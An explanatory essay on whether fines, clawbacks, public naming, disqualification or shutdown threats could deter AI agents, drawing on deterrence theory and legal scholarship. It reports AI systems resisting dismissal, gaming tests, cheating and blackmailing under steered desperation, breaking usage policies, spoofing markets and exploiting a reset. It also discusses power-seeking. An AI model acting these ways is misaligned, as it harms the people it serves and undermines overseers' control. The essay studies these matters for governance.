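# Can sanctions steer an AI system's behaviour? Fines, clawbacks, public naming, disqualification and the threat of shutdown

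## What are sanctions meant to do, and why aim them at an AI?

A sanction is a penalty that an authority imposes for breaking a rule, such as a fine, a prison term, the loss of a licence or a published reprimand. Sanctions work on people, so far as they do, because most people want money, liberty, work and a good name, and will give up some chances of gain to keep them. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some of the work governed by rules backed by sanctions. When such a system breaks a rule, courts and regulators normally look for a person or company to hold responsible. An alternative is to sanction the system itself by fining it, naming it in public, barring it from a role or threatening to shut it down. Whether that could change the system's behaviour depends on how sanctions change people's behaviour and on what sort of thing an AI system is.

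### How deterrence works

Deterrence is prevention through expectation. An actor expects a sanction, wants to avoid it, and so does not commit the breach. The economist Gary Becker gave the idea its classic economic form in 1968. In the simplest version, G is what the actor gains from a breach, p is the probability of a sanction, and L is the loss that the sanction would bring. The model predicts that the actor will hold back when

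p × L > G

Suppose a chief executive can lift her bonus from $600,000 to $1 million by booking next year's sales in this year's accounts. Her gain is $400,000. If she has a 10% chance of being caught, and getting caught would cost her $3 million in fines, repaid bonus and lost earnings, her expected loss is $300,000 and the fraud pays. Raise the chance of detection to 20% and the expected loss becomes $600,000, so the fraud no longer pays. Doubling the loss to $6 million while leaving the chance at 10% gives the same $600,000. (The sum treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $3 million as equal to a certain loss of $300,000. A cautious executive would need less deterring than that.)

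Although catching more offenders and punishing them harder are interchangeable on paper, the certainty of being caught deters real people much more than the severity of the punishment, according to the public-policy scholar Daniel Nagin in *Deterrence*. He bases this partly on five studies of the threat of prison that he finds convincing, three of which found no deterrent effect. In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors began sending felons caught with guns to the federal courts, which gave far longer sentences, but this had no apparent effect on gun crime. In Florida, offending barely changed at the age of 18, when the harsher adult courts take over. In a national survey, young men rated their chance of being jailed for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they came of age, but there was no convincing sign that they behaved differently.

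The other two studies did find an effect. Californians with two "strikes" on their record, who faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than comparable people with one, a small effect for so severe a threat. The more striking result came from a randomised trial on people who had not paid court-ordered fines. The prospect of a short spell in jail got them to pay when it was imminent and close to certain. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin takes from the name the point that certainty deters only when it leads to a consequence the person dislikes, even if that consequence is mild.

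The severity of a penalty has a weak effect partly because offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US National Institute of Justice, makes this point and adds that a visible police officer is more likely to influence them than a new law with longer sentences. Nagin also points to the informal consequences of getting caught, such as censure from family and friends and the loss of social and economic standing. These can be far worse than the formal penalty, and an arrest may trigger them whatever the court later decides.

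Most of this evidence concerns street crime, and executives who commit fraud are a different kind of offender. Planned crimes are easier to deter than crimes of addiction or sudden emotion, according to the Minnesota House Research Department's *Deterrence Theory in Criminal Justice Policy*. Accounting fraud takes planning, and the person planning it can look up the penalty. The severity of a penalty may therefore matter more to executives than to street criminals, though the studies that Nagin reviews do not test that.

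### Four sanctions and what they take

A clawback takes back pay that an executive has already received. In the United States its main legal basis is Rule 10D-1 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. The SEC's guide, *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2023), explains that the rule applies when a listed company has to correct its accounts because of a material failure to comply with financial reporting requirements. The company must then work out what incentive pay its current and former executive officers would have received on the corrected figures, and recover the excess for the three preceding financial years. The company may not compensate them for the loss, and an exchange can delist a company that fails to enforce its clawback policy. The chief executive in the example would hand back $400,000, calculated before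 tax.

That figure equals her gain, so a clawback cannot deter her by itself. When L equals G, the expected loss is less than the gain unless detection is certain. At worst she ends up back where she started, and if she escapes detection she keeps the money. In its 2022 release adopting the rule, the SEC expects only that the rule will "reduce the financial benefits" of improper accounting and so discourage it further.

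Public naming damages a person's standing, and with it the trust of future employers, lenders and colleagues. The clawback rule also uses publicity in a small way. If one of a company's "named executive officers", the handful of top managers whose pay it must publish, still owes money 180 days after the company fixed the sum, the company must disclose how much that person owes. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to narrow that group at most companies from five or more people to two, the principal executive and financial officers. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that the existing requirements remain in force for now.

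Disqualification bars a person from a line of work. Under section 6 of the UK's *Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986*, a court must disqualify a director of a company that has become insolvent or been dissolved if it finds that the director's conduct makes them unfit to take part in managing a company. The ban lasts from two to fifteen years and covers more than serving as a director. Section 1, as quoted by the law firm Kangs Solicitors, also prohibits a disqualified person from taking part "directly or indirectly" in promoting, forming or managing any company without a court's permission.

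The Act also provides the remaining two sanctions, public naming and fines. Section 18 has the government keep a public register of disqualification orders, which is the simplest form of official naming. Section 13 makes it a crime to breach an order, punishable by a fine, up to two years in prison, or both. Like a clawback, a fine takes money, but its size isn't tied to what the offender gained. A legislature can set it high enough that the expected penalty exceeds the gain from a breach even when detection is unlikely, provided the offender has the money to pay.

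### Purposes other than deterrence

As well as deterring, sanctions can incapacitate, which means preventing a breach by removing the power to commit it, whatever the actor wants. A prisoner cannot burgle houses while in prison, and a disqualified director cannot lawfully run another company, whether or not the threat of the sanction worried them. Long prison sentences keep people off the street but probably do little to deter future crime, according to the National Institute of Justice's summary of the research. The older statistical studies of imprisonment did not separate the two effects, which is one reason Nagin gives them little weight. If crime falls when more people are in prison, the fall alone does not show whether anyone was deterred.

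Compensation makes good a loss. The clawback rule is closer to compensation than its name suggests, because executives must repay even if they had nothing to do with the error. On the reading of the statute in the SEC's adopting release, the money should belong to the shareholders. Public condemnation marks conduct as wrong in front of everyone else, as when a court finds a director unfit and a register records the finding. It does so even if the director no longer cares.

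A sanction on a human offender usually serves these purposes together, so lawyers can be imprecise about which one explains its effect. That imprecision causes problems with an AI system. Switching a system off incapacitates it, but this is no evidence that the threat of shutdown would have changed anything the system did beforehand.

### Companies, the earlier puzzle

Courts already punish one kind of offender that has no body, the corporation. Edward Thurlow, Lord Chancellor of England in the late eighteenth century, is supposed to have complained that corporations have neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned, and therefore do as they like. The wording varies between retellings, but the difficulty is real. A company can pay a fine, but nobody can imprison it, and it feels no shame. The money for the fine comes from shareholders who may have known nothing about the offence.

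The evidence on deterring companies is mixed. Schell-Busey and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, pooled 58 studies of corporate crime, covering new laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and combinations of these. Regulatory policy was the only measure that had a significant deterrent effect on companies when used alone, and that result did not hold across all types of study. Combinations worked more consistently.

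The law answered Thurlow partly by sanctioning individuals inside the company, through clawbacks and disqualification orders. These individuals can steer the company away from a breach, and they have a reason to because they don't want to lose their pay or careers. Sanctions can also reach the developers who built an AI system and the operator who deploys it and sets its task. But there is no executive inside the system who makes its choices and fears the consequences. For a sanction to work on the AI itself, something in how the AI operates has to take the place of that fear.

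### AI systems on boards

For a long time the question was purely academic. Company boards have made it a little more concrete, because board members can already be sanctioned as individuals.

In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that it had appointed a program called Vital to its board. Vital analysed data on life-science companies to help the firm choose investments. Early press reports said it had a vote equal to those of the human directors, but later accounts describe something closer to an observer whose analysis the directors agreed to consult. In 2024 International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, gave an AI system named Aiden Insight a board seat as an observer with no vote.

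Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further in October 2025, when it presented SKAI, a system built on the Kazakh language model Alem LLM, as a "digital independent member" of its board with voting rights. According to the fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. The fund's later report, *Board of Directors*, lists SKAI as one of eight members, alongside the prime minister, and gives its joining date as 26 September 2025. In Birchall (2026), *Bots in the boardroom*, the fund's chief executive says SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting. Kazakhstan's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

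The same Samruk-Kazyna report says that members serve terms of up to three years and can be re-elected if their performance review is satisfactory. The prospect of re-election gives a human member a mild, ongoing incentive to perform well. The report does not explain what it would mean for SKAI to want another term.

Such cases are rare. A headhunter whom Birchall interviewed knew of boards that had given a bot a seat and a vote, but called it "very uncommon". Most boards that use AI have it summarise papers, tidy minutes or argue the other side of a proposal. Lloyds Banking Group, a British bank, uses an AI agent to plan agendas and provide analysis before high-level meetings. Even the head of a firm that sells AI software to boards told Birchall that giving AI a formal legal vote would be "a dangerous leap".

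In many places the law doesn't allow an AI system to be a company director. Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated, requires in section 141(b) of its *General Corporation Law* that every director "shall be a natural person", meaning a human being. In the UK, section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires only one director to be a natural person, and the others may be any legal person, including another company. Parliament passed a ban on most corporate directors in 2015, but the law firm Burness Paull says in *Appointing and resigning company directors* that it has yet to take effect. An AI system still can't be a director in the UK, because it is not a legal person, but a company could hold a seat and follow an AI's output when it votes.

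Daeenabi, in a note in the *Hastings Law Journal*, argues that American companies should be free to choose AI directors in addition to human ones. Zhaoyi Li's *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), which Heminway (2026) reviews in *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, suggests that an AI agent could effectively fill a decision-making role like a human's in corporate governance. One objection to such proposals, which a fund-services executive put to Birchall, is that "a bot cannot be held personally responsible in law." A legislature could change the law, but it would still have to find a form of responsibility that made some difference to the bot.

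### What an AI agent is made of

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. Its central part is a model, usually a language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The model's output depends on its weights, the billions of stored numbers that make it up. The weights are a computer file, so they can be copied exactly.

Developers set a model's weights in training by running it on enormous numbers of examples and tasks, scoring its output, and adjusting the weights slightly to make better-scoring output more likely. After many rounds, the model's behaviour tends to bring about certain results. Here, "objective" means that tendency plus whatever the current instructions add to it. The word need not imply that the system wants anything. After training, developers normally leave the weights fixed while people use the model.

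Each running copy of a model is an instance, with its own conversation or task. Thousands of instances can run from the same weights at once. One might check invoices in Leeds while another drafts contracts in Ohio, and neither has automatic access to the other's work. An instance works from its context, which is the text available to it as it runs, including the operator's instructions. A programmer turns the model into an agent by connecting it to other software. The model produces a command, such as to search a database or pay a supplier. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it.

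When an instance ends, its context is lost unless the software saves some of it. An agent's memory is usually a file of notes that the software loads into the context of a later instance. Without that file, an instance that starts on Tuesday has no record of what another did on Monday, even though both run on identical weights.

An AI system can be penalised in two ways. A training penalty is a negative score during training, and it changes the weights. An announced penalty is text in the context, where the operator tells the agent while it is working that a breach will bring a fine or a shutdown. This leaves the weights unchanged. The announced penalty resembles the chief executive's situation, since she too learns of the sanction before she acts and can take it into account, but in her case the sanction would take $3 million that she would miss.

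## Why do fines, clawbacks, naming and disqualification mean so little to an AI?

Suppose an AI agent prepares the company's accounts and makes the false entry the chief executive was considering, booking next year's sales this year. If its objective is to report strong revenue, the entry serves that objective, so the breach brings a gain even though nobody gets a bonus. It is less clear what the agent could lose. Each of the four sanctions takes away something different, and deters only an offender who has that thing and minds losing it.

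### Pay and money

A clawback takes back pay that someone has already received. The chief executive would have to repay the inflated part of her bonus, but the agent received no bonus to repay. The company pays the developer for the agent's work, so demanding a refund would sanction the developer.

An operator could open an account for the agent and credit it with a bonus, but the bonus would matter only if the agent wanted the money. Even a far more advanced system might not, according to Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*. Rhee, a law professor, imagines a future self-aware AI that manages a firm as a legal person in its own right. He starts from the politician Mitt Romney's 2011 remark that "Everything corporations earn ultimately goes to people." A company is a legal device with no desires, but its ultimate owners are human beings who want the money. Rhee's AI manager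 has no such human being behind it, and the AI itself would presumably get nothing out of wealth. He concludes that it could run a firm but could not be the ultimate owner.

Rhee assumes this more than he proves it. Money serves many ends besides comfort, so one could reply that an agent pursuing any goal will respond to a financial cost that gets in its way. But an agent could find money useful for a task without wanting a bonus of its own.

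A fine has to come out of the offender's own money. Some AI agents can already spend money, and the payments company Stripe has built tools for their transactions, as the law professor Noam Kolt notes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). But an agent with a company card is spending the company's money, so if a court fined the agent, the company would have to pay.

Companies don't feel a desire for money either, yet regulators fine them all the time. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues in *How do we hold AI itself accountable?* (2018) that treating companies as legal persons works only so far as the people who control them suffer when the company does wrong. It stops working with shell companies, which their owners set up to shield themselves from legal action and can abandon without regret. Fining an AI agent with its own bank account would fail for much the same reason if nobody behind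 it cared about the balance.

### Standing and office

Public naming works only on an offender that wants to keep its reputation. If Kazakhstan's financial regulator published a reprimand of SKAI, the AI system on the board of the country's sovereign wealth fund, the other directors might trust SKAI less, and the fund might replace it. But SKAI would have no record of the reprimand at its next meeting unless somebody added it to its context or stored documents. With an ordinary agent, the instance that made a false entry would probably have ended long before a regulator published anything.

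A person also carries one name through a whole career, whereas a model's name covers thousands of instances, nearly all of which had no part in the breach. The name also belongs to the developer's product. The legal scholars Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira, whom Kolt cites, argue that the producers of AI systems may be highly sensitive to reputational damage. That would give a developer a reason to fix the model, but the sanction would be on the developer rather than the AI.

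Disqualification deters only those who have a career to lose or at least want to hold office. A banned director loses income and status for years, and may have to give up the only work she knows. If a court barred an AI agent from preparing accounts, the agent would lose no income and would not face years without work. Other instances of the same model would carry on with other tasks. The ban would still stop the agent from preparing accounts, whether or not the prospect of it affected the agent's behaviour.

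A proposal by Rhee shows how little office means to such a manager. He worries that investors could lose a valuable AI manager when its firm fails, so he suggests that they register a spare company at the outset and attach the same AI to both. If the first company dissolves, the AI starts work at the second. A company's insolvency can lead to disqualification proceedings against a British director, but in Rhee's plan it is an administrative problem for the investors, and the AI's own wish to stay in post plays no part.

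### Why the penalties have no grip

Kolt compares AI agents with the human agents that law and economics have long studied, such as employees, brokers and company managers. Their principals, the people they act for, can dismiss them. Courts and regulators can fine them, take away their licences or imprison them, and other people can shun them. Kolt argues that AI agents do not by default explicitly value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or imprisonment would deter them. Stigma also fails to deter an agent that is insensitive to its reputation. Dismissal is possible, but it may be expensive when the agent does important work, and a capable agent might resist it.

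Kolt's claim is about what agents value "by default", when nobody has set out to make them value anything in particular, and it leaves open what a developer could build. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize." On their view, a penalty can deter a robot only if its algorithm treats the penalty as a loss. Kolt also points to research on AI systems with "power-seeking" tendencies, which might make them less indifferent than he supposes.

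In the deterrence model, the loss from a sanction, L, has to be a loss by the actor's own measure. If a fine has no effect on the agent's objective, L is zero, and so is p × L, even when detection is certain.

Kolt also objects that incentives often address the wrong problem. A human manager who harms the owners may well have chosen to put herself first, but an AI agent often does harm because it lacks the ability to do the job, which a threat can't supply. For example, a customer-service agent may meet an unfamiliar question and get the company's policy wrong. This argument has limits, since the threat of liability also makes people more careful, and an agent that checked its answers before sending them would make fewer mistakes. But the threat would prompt checking only if the agent took it into account.

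Bryson says an entity can be a legal person only if it can know the law and act on it for itself, and if the law's penalties can dissuade it. She thinks the law exists mostly to dissuade, and gives the example of the large award in the 1990s to a woman badly burned by McDonald's coffee. In Bryson's telling, the woman didn't need that much money, but a smaller sum would not have persuaded the company to serve its coffee cooler. Jail and fines work on people because people, like other social animals, have a deep aversion to isolation and to losing power. Even a guppy can die of stress when it is cut off from its group. AI systems, by contrast, don't mind when their owners switch them off or replace them with newer ones.

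Bryson's condition would be too strict as a test for individuals. A dying man with no family and no savings may be impossible to deter with any penalty, but he is still a legal person. Some legal systems also give personhood to idols, and in one case to a river. Bryson explains this by their need for protection. Her condition makes better sense as a rule about which classes of thing should bear legal duties. If a legislature gave duties to a class of things that no penalty could dissuade, it would be relying on some other means to make them comply.

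### The loyal manager

Rhee counts an AI's indifference to money as a great advantage. A human manager costs the owners her pay plus whatever she diverts to herself or loses through neglect. An AI manager would take no pay, so the chief executive's $1 million would go to the owners. Rhee argues that it would also be a better fiduciary, someone legally obliged to act with care and loyalty in another's interests. He thinks most of the tangled litigation over these duties comes from people trying to get a larger share of the money. An AI would be free of "ego, divided loyalties, personal ambition" and the like, and could just follow the rules, which he considers fairly simple.

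If an AI manager has no use for money, however, the threat of losing it gives the AI no reason to behave. Greed tempts a human manager to embezzle, but it also makes a fine hurt. The missing threat hardly matters for embezzlement, because an AI that doesn't want money gains nothing by stealing it. But the AI still gains from the false entry in the accounts, because that entry serves its objective of reporting strong revenue. G is therefore still positive, while L has fallen to zero.

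Rhee's inference therefore holds best for self-dealing. For other kinds of misconduct, he assumes that the AI has had "proper training, and installation of priorities", including a priority on obeying the law. If the training succeeds, the AI complies whether or not it cares about money, but if it fails, the AI's indifference to money removes one of the usual ways of correcting it. Rhee calls AI managers "a moral blackbox" and would keep them out of the boardrooms and executive offices of corporations, though he would allow them to run partnerships and other private firms that aren't corporations.

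A developer could make financial penalties a threat again by training an agent to care about its own money. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who sees an irony in this, because an AI that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else, and agency law exists to solve that problem. Likewise, an agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. With money at least, making an agent easier to deter makes it less trustworthy in the sense that Rhee values.

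Rhee's own safeguards mostly don't depend on what the AI wants. He would require funds to meet claims against the AI, so that victims are compensated, and a quick way for its owners to remove it. In a follow-up, *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* (2026), he adds contractual duties and close monitoring by the owners. Because the owners have a use for money, their possible liability to third parties gives them a reason to monitor the AI.

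### Sanctions made for software

Fines and clawbacks were never meant for software, so a legislature might do better with penalties that fit it. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) considers such penalties, starting from an old view of law as commands backed by threats. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes illustrated this view with a "bad man" who cares only about the material consequences of his actions. To govern AI agents this way, the authorities would disable, deregister, modify or destroy agents that broke the law, confiscate their assets, or ban them from certain activities.

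Kolt sees three difficulties. Developers and users may be reluctant to build agents open to such sanctions, because a disabled agent earns nothing. If agents become more capable than people, disabling or destroying them may be impossible in practice. And even if the authorities could carry out all these sanctions, the threat might not deter AI agents, because their motives may differ greatly from those of people and companies in both content and structure.

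Legislation could deal with developers' reluctance, much as the clawback rule requires companies to recover pay from their own executives. Disabling an agent gets harder as its abilities grow, but Kolt raises this problem mainly about systems that outperform humans. The problem of motives already applies to the agent preparing the accounts today. A law requiring developers to install an off switch would not by itself give the agent any tendency to avoid having it pressed.

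Kolt's alternative comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart thought that people in a healthy legal system take an "internal point of view" towards the law, using its rules as standards for judging their own conduct as well as other people's. An AI agent with that attitude would comply even when nobody was watching, and might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. Kolt regards it as an open question whether anyone can build such an agent. It would also be hard to recognise, since AI agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without achieving what it was meant to measure.

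### Talking as if it minds

A weak point in the argument so far is that language models learn from text written by people who dread disgrace and poverty, and can write very convincingly about shame or loss. If a model pleads with its operator not to name it in public, perhaps naming can influence its behaviour after all.

Bryson writes that it is easy to make a program that outputs "Don't put me in jail!" but much harder to give it the aversion that makes a person say it. She imagines a robot with a bomb that goes off when the robot has been alone for five minutes. Solitude would be far more destructive to the robot than to a human, but it would not necessarily motivate the robot at all. She asks which part of a phone would care if the phone were fitted with such a bomb.

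This reasoning suits a device made of separate parts but is less convincing for a language-model agent. The same network that reads about the bomb also chooses the next action, so the information can at least reach the choice. There is also evidence that emotional concepts inside a model influence what it does. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of concepts such as desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. When the researchers strengthened or weakened such representations, the model's rates of blackmail, flattery and cheating on tasks changed, according to the summary in Zare (2026), *Functional Emotion Without Character*.

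These results show that a model's emotional vocabulary is connected to its behaviour, but not that the model has a reputation or a future it wants to protect. As Zare points out, a model can represent fear while attributing it to a character in a story. It may have learned how fear, anger and shame relate simply by learning to predict human text. Shame also requires a self that others can expose, a past that belongs to that self, and a future standing that the exposure can damage.

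Even if the threat of a penalty did affect an AI agent's emotions, it might make the agent more desperate and so more likely to cheat. Stanford's Luo Lab, describing the same study, reports that the model began to cheat on a test when researchers strengthened its representation of desperation. Anthropic suggests that strengthening representations of calm could make a model less likely to write code that games its tests.

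Giving in to a threat doesn't prove that a model minds it either. For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens the person a model is making decisions for. In one, a dishonest firm tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours about him. The researchers also wrote pointless versions of the threats, such as "suspend your campaign or I'll spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas". In preliminary tests, even strong models often gave in to the pointless threats as much as to the real ones, while some other models seemed inclined never to give in. The researchers had to add instructions to the prompt before running their main experiments.

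They suggest that the pattern comes from the training text. People seldom make pointless threats, so when a character threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread, the other character probably has some reason to fear it, and a model can reasonably predict that they will give in. The threats in this study targeted the user, not the model, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in 2024, so newer models may be better at telling serious threats from pointless ones. But the finding gives anyone testing sanctions on AI agents a useful control. If an agent behaves just as well when the operator threatens to bake a pizza as when the operator threatens a fine, the fine isn't causing the good behaviour.

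Zare proposes a test that separates a real loss from a description of one. An agent gets a budget, such as a fixed number of tool uses, and the software enforces it. The researchers then check whether running low changes the agent's planning in a way that reading about a low budget does not. They compare the two because an agent can ignore a sentence about a shortage, and a later instruction can contradict it, but the agent cannot keep using tools once it has no uses left. The same design would work for a penalty. One group of agents would read that a breach halves the remaining budget, while for another group the software would actually halve it after a breach.

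A more demanding test checks whether a system has a stable disposition. Researchers put the system under sustained pressure, remove the pressure, and watch whether its conduct recovers in new situations with no reminder of the original instructions. They compare it with a system that behaves identically under evaluation but for a different reason, such as a prompt instead of training. This comes close to what Hart's internal point of view would require, although Zare warns that a bad disposition can be as stable as a good one.

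A sanction can deter someone without making them respect the rule, as when a driver slows down only for speed cameras. To test whether a fine deters an AI agent, a researcher would vary the size of the fine and the chance of detection and count the breaches. If the fine works as a deterrent, breaches should fall as either one rises, and a pointless threat should have no effect. The agent's statements about shame would not settle whether the fine deters it.

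## Under what conditions could a penalty change what an AI does?

An AI agent with no use for wealth can still need money to do its job. A purchasing agent needs a budget, an agent that runs a vending machine needs stock, and both need computing power to run. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, base their case for sanctioning AI agents on this dependence. They argue that a legal penalty will influence a competent agent as long as it sets back whatever the agent is pursuing and the agent learns of it while working. In their view, this holds even if the agent never encountered the penalty in training and does not think it ought to obey the law.

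Arbel and colleagues take their evidence mostly from the ordinary behaviour of AI agents. If a software library is unavailable, an agent looks for another way to do the job. If the hardware is old and slow, it moves the work to the cloud. They treat a legal penalty as one more disadvantage that could lead an agent to choose a different route. They add that even very simple organisms respond to incentives. *E. coli* bacteria move towards nutrients and away from toxins, and the dodder, a parasitic vine, grows towards tomato plants rather than wheat.

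This argument is compatible with much of what the sceptics say. Kolt doubts that AI agents value money or freedom by default, and Arbel and colleagues can agree with him, because they use words like "want" only to describe behaviour. On their account, a fine can influence an agent that doesn't fear it, as long as the agent can recognise that it will fail at its task without the money.

They also explain why the law might sanction the agent and not just the company behind it. Suppose a Wal-Mart employee went on a killing spree and the law could punish only Wal-Mart. The employee knows what he is planning and can simply choose not to do it, while his managers may have been unable to find out. Likewise, an AI agent that organises an event makes many decisions that nobody reviews, and reviewing them all would cancel out the benefit of using an agent.

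Everyday evidence shows that agents respond to obstacles they run into, such as a missing library, but this is weak evidence that they would respond to the threat of a fine. A missing library stops the agent immediately, because the software returns an error however the agent interprets it. A fine is a future event that may never happen. While the agent is deciding what to do, the fine exists only as text in its context, if it is there at all, so it can deter the agent only through what the agent has read about it.

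### The online simulation

Arbel and colleagues offer an interactive online simulation in which real large language models face changing legal incentives. They urge sceptical readers to try it and see how the models adapt as expected payoffs shift, even in situations new to the models. They name no models and report no results where they present the simulation, so it is better treated as a demonstration than as an experiment.

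A demonstration like this can show that a stated penalty affects a model's choice, which is enough to refute the claim that language models ignore penalties altogether. If, over repeated runs, a model breaks a rule when the fine is $100 but keeps it when the fine is $10,000, and nothing else has changed, the size of the fine made the difference.

The simulation can't show why the model changed its choice. Language models have been trained on many economics exercises in which the right answer is to multiply the fine by the chance of being caught and compare the result with the gain. A model can solve such an exercise for an imaginary character who minds paying, just as models in earlier tests gave in to pointless threats because a character in a story would. A simulation also makes the decision easier by setting out the payoffs. An agent halfway through a week of real purchasing would have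 to notice that a rule applied, remember the penalty and estimate its chance of being caught.

*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* proposes a stricter approach, using games and human benchmarks from decades of experiments on people. Researchers would vary the payoffs, an AI model's beliefs and its available actions in controlled games, then estimate its preferences from its choices. Varying the fine separately from the believed chance of detection would show whether the AI combines the two, as the deterrence model predicts, or just reacts to a large number.

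### Machines designed to count the cost

In *'Hard AI Crime'*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) describe a machine that a sanction would be certain to influence. They consider conduct that would be a crime if a person did it, but is committed by an AI system when no human involved is criminally responsible. Their main example is a profit-maximising trading agent that discovers "spoofing", the placing of large orders that it intends to cancel before anyone can fill them. After the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, the authorities traced a spoofing program to Navinder Sarao, who had been working from his parents' house in Britain. If an agent learned to spoof by itself, there may be no criminally responsible person to find.

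Nerantzi and Sartor think it makes no sense to blame an AI agent that can't respond to moral reasons. But they argue that it can still be deterred if it is what they call a *machina economica*, a machine version of the perfectly rational person in economics textbooks. This machine predicts the results of its possible actions, scores them all on one scale that includes money gained and lost, and takes the action with the highest expected score.

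In their example, market manipulation earns the agent 10 units, or 8 if someone detects it, because detection damages its reputation. The chance of detection is 20%, and honest trading earns 2 units either way. The expected score from manipulation is

0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6

so the agent manipulates the market. If the law adds a sanction of 100 units, the sum becomes

0.2 × (8 − 100) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4

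and the agent trades honestly. With these figures, any sanction above 38 would be enough. If the chance of detection were only 5%, the sanction would have to exceed 158, and a sanction of 100 would no longer work.

Critics of Becker's economic theory of crime object that real offenders are badly informed and don't make the calculations it assumes, and that it is wrong to use people as instruments for deterring crime. Nerantzi and Sartor reply that neither objection applies to a machine that engineers have designed to calculate and that has no moral rights. This is a good answer for such machines, but they said in 2024 that these were rare and mostly confined to laboratories and universities. Today's language-model agents are far more common, but they have no explicit table of scores that anyone could add a fine to. They may also weigh the same fine differently from one task to the next.

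Nerantzi and Sartor would therefore require deployers to build in a compliance mechanism where suitable technology exists. *AI Crime*, a research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, develops a similar idea, an "AI deterrence formula" installed in advance. The project proposes punishing only humans who fail to install such a mechanism or delegate carelessly to an agent.

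Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, argue that a sanction deters a robot only if the robot's algorithm takes it into account, and they expect this to be hard to arrange. A share-trading system already counts money, but a parole algorithm may minimise reoffending and a self-driving car may minimise travel time. Before a fine could influence either, somebody would have to convert dollars into reoffences or minutes. The designers would also have to predict what a jury would award for each kind of harm, including deaths. Juries tend to punish companies that write down a price for a human life, so making this calculation could increase the damages.

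However, Lemley and Casey see one advantage in deterring machines rather than people. Becker's theory suggests that the authorities can save money by catching few offenders and punishing them severely. This seems unfair to people, because a 10% chance of ten years in prison ruins an unlucky few, while a certain one-year sentence would treat all offenders alike. Few would object to treating robots unequally. And unlike people, a machine that correctly multiplied the penalty by the chance of incurring it would respond as much to the penalty's severity as to its certainty.

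### Six conditions and an example

For an announced penalty to deter an AI agent, these accounts together require that:

- the penalty harms the agent's objective;
- the agent knows the rule and the penalty when it acts;
- the agent is able to act otherwise;
- there is a real chance of detection;
- the penalty falls within the agent's horizon, meaning the period over which its objective counts results;
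- neither the agent nor its owner can pass the penalty on to someone else.

People can easily misjudge what harms an agent's objective. Lemley and Casey describe engineers who were training a drone to stay inside a circle and head for the centre. Whenever it left the circle, which the engineers saw as a failure, they switched it off and carried it back in. The drone began to turn away from the centre when it was near the edge and fly out of the circle, because being carried back had become the best way to reach the centre.

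Knowing a rule isn't enough to make an AI follow it. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports on simulated deployments in which all 16 models tested did things that their own developers' usage policies prohibit. The rate ranged from 2% of runs for Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3, and nine models did so in most of their runs. These figures concern rules and instructions, so they don't show how much a penalty would improve compliance.

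A hypothetical purchasing agent shows how the conditions work together. Its objective is to fill as many orders as possible by the end of the quarter from a fixed budget. It can buy from a cheaper supplier that hasn't passed a legally required safety inspection, and the saving would pay for 10 extra orders. If the regulator finds out, it will take enough money from the agent's budget to pay for 40 orders. The chance of detection is 0.3, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 40 = 12 orders. That is more than the gain of 10, so using the supplier would reduce the expected number of orders filled by 2.

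The table changes one condition at a time.

| Situation | Gain from the breach | Expected loss as the agent counts it | Does the breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine comes out of the agent's budget | 10 orders | 0.3 × 40 = 12 orders | No |
| The owner pays the fine from another account | 10 orders | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | Yes |
| Nobody tells the agent about the fine | 10 orders | 0, because it leaves the fine out of the sum | Yes |
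| The task ends before the fine is due | 10 orders | 0.3 × 0 = 0 | Yes |

When the owner pays the penalty, the regulator collects the same amount as before, but the agent can still fill all its orders. The owner has a reason to change the agent's instructions, though the agent has no reason of its own to comply.

The agent that isn't told about the fine is worse off, because the fine still comes out of its budget. On average it loses 12 orders to gain 10, and the fine doesn't deter it. A human buyer might have read about the law in a newspaper or heard that a colleague was fined. An AI agent could have learned about the law in training, but it may not connect the law with the purchase it is making unless someone puts the rule in its context.

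Timing matters because AI agents often have short tasks and regulators are slow. If an agent's objective counts only orders filled by the end of March, a fine in May has no effect on that objective. Taking the fine out of the next quarter's budget would not help if another instance does the buying by then, unless the first agent's objective also covers those later orders.

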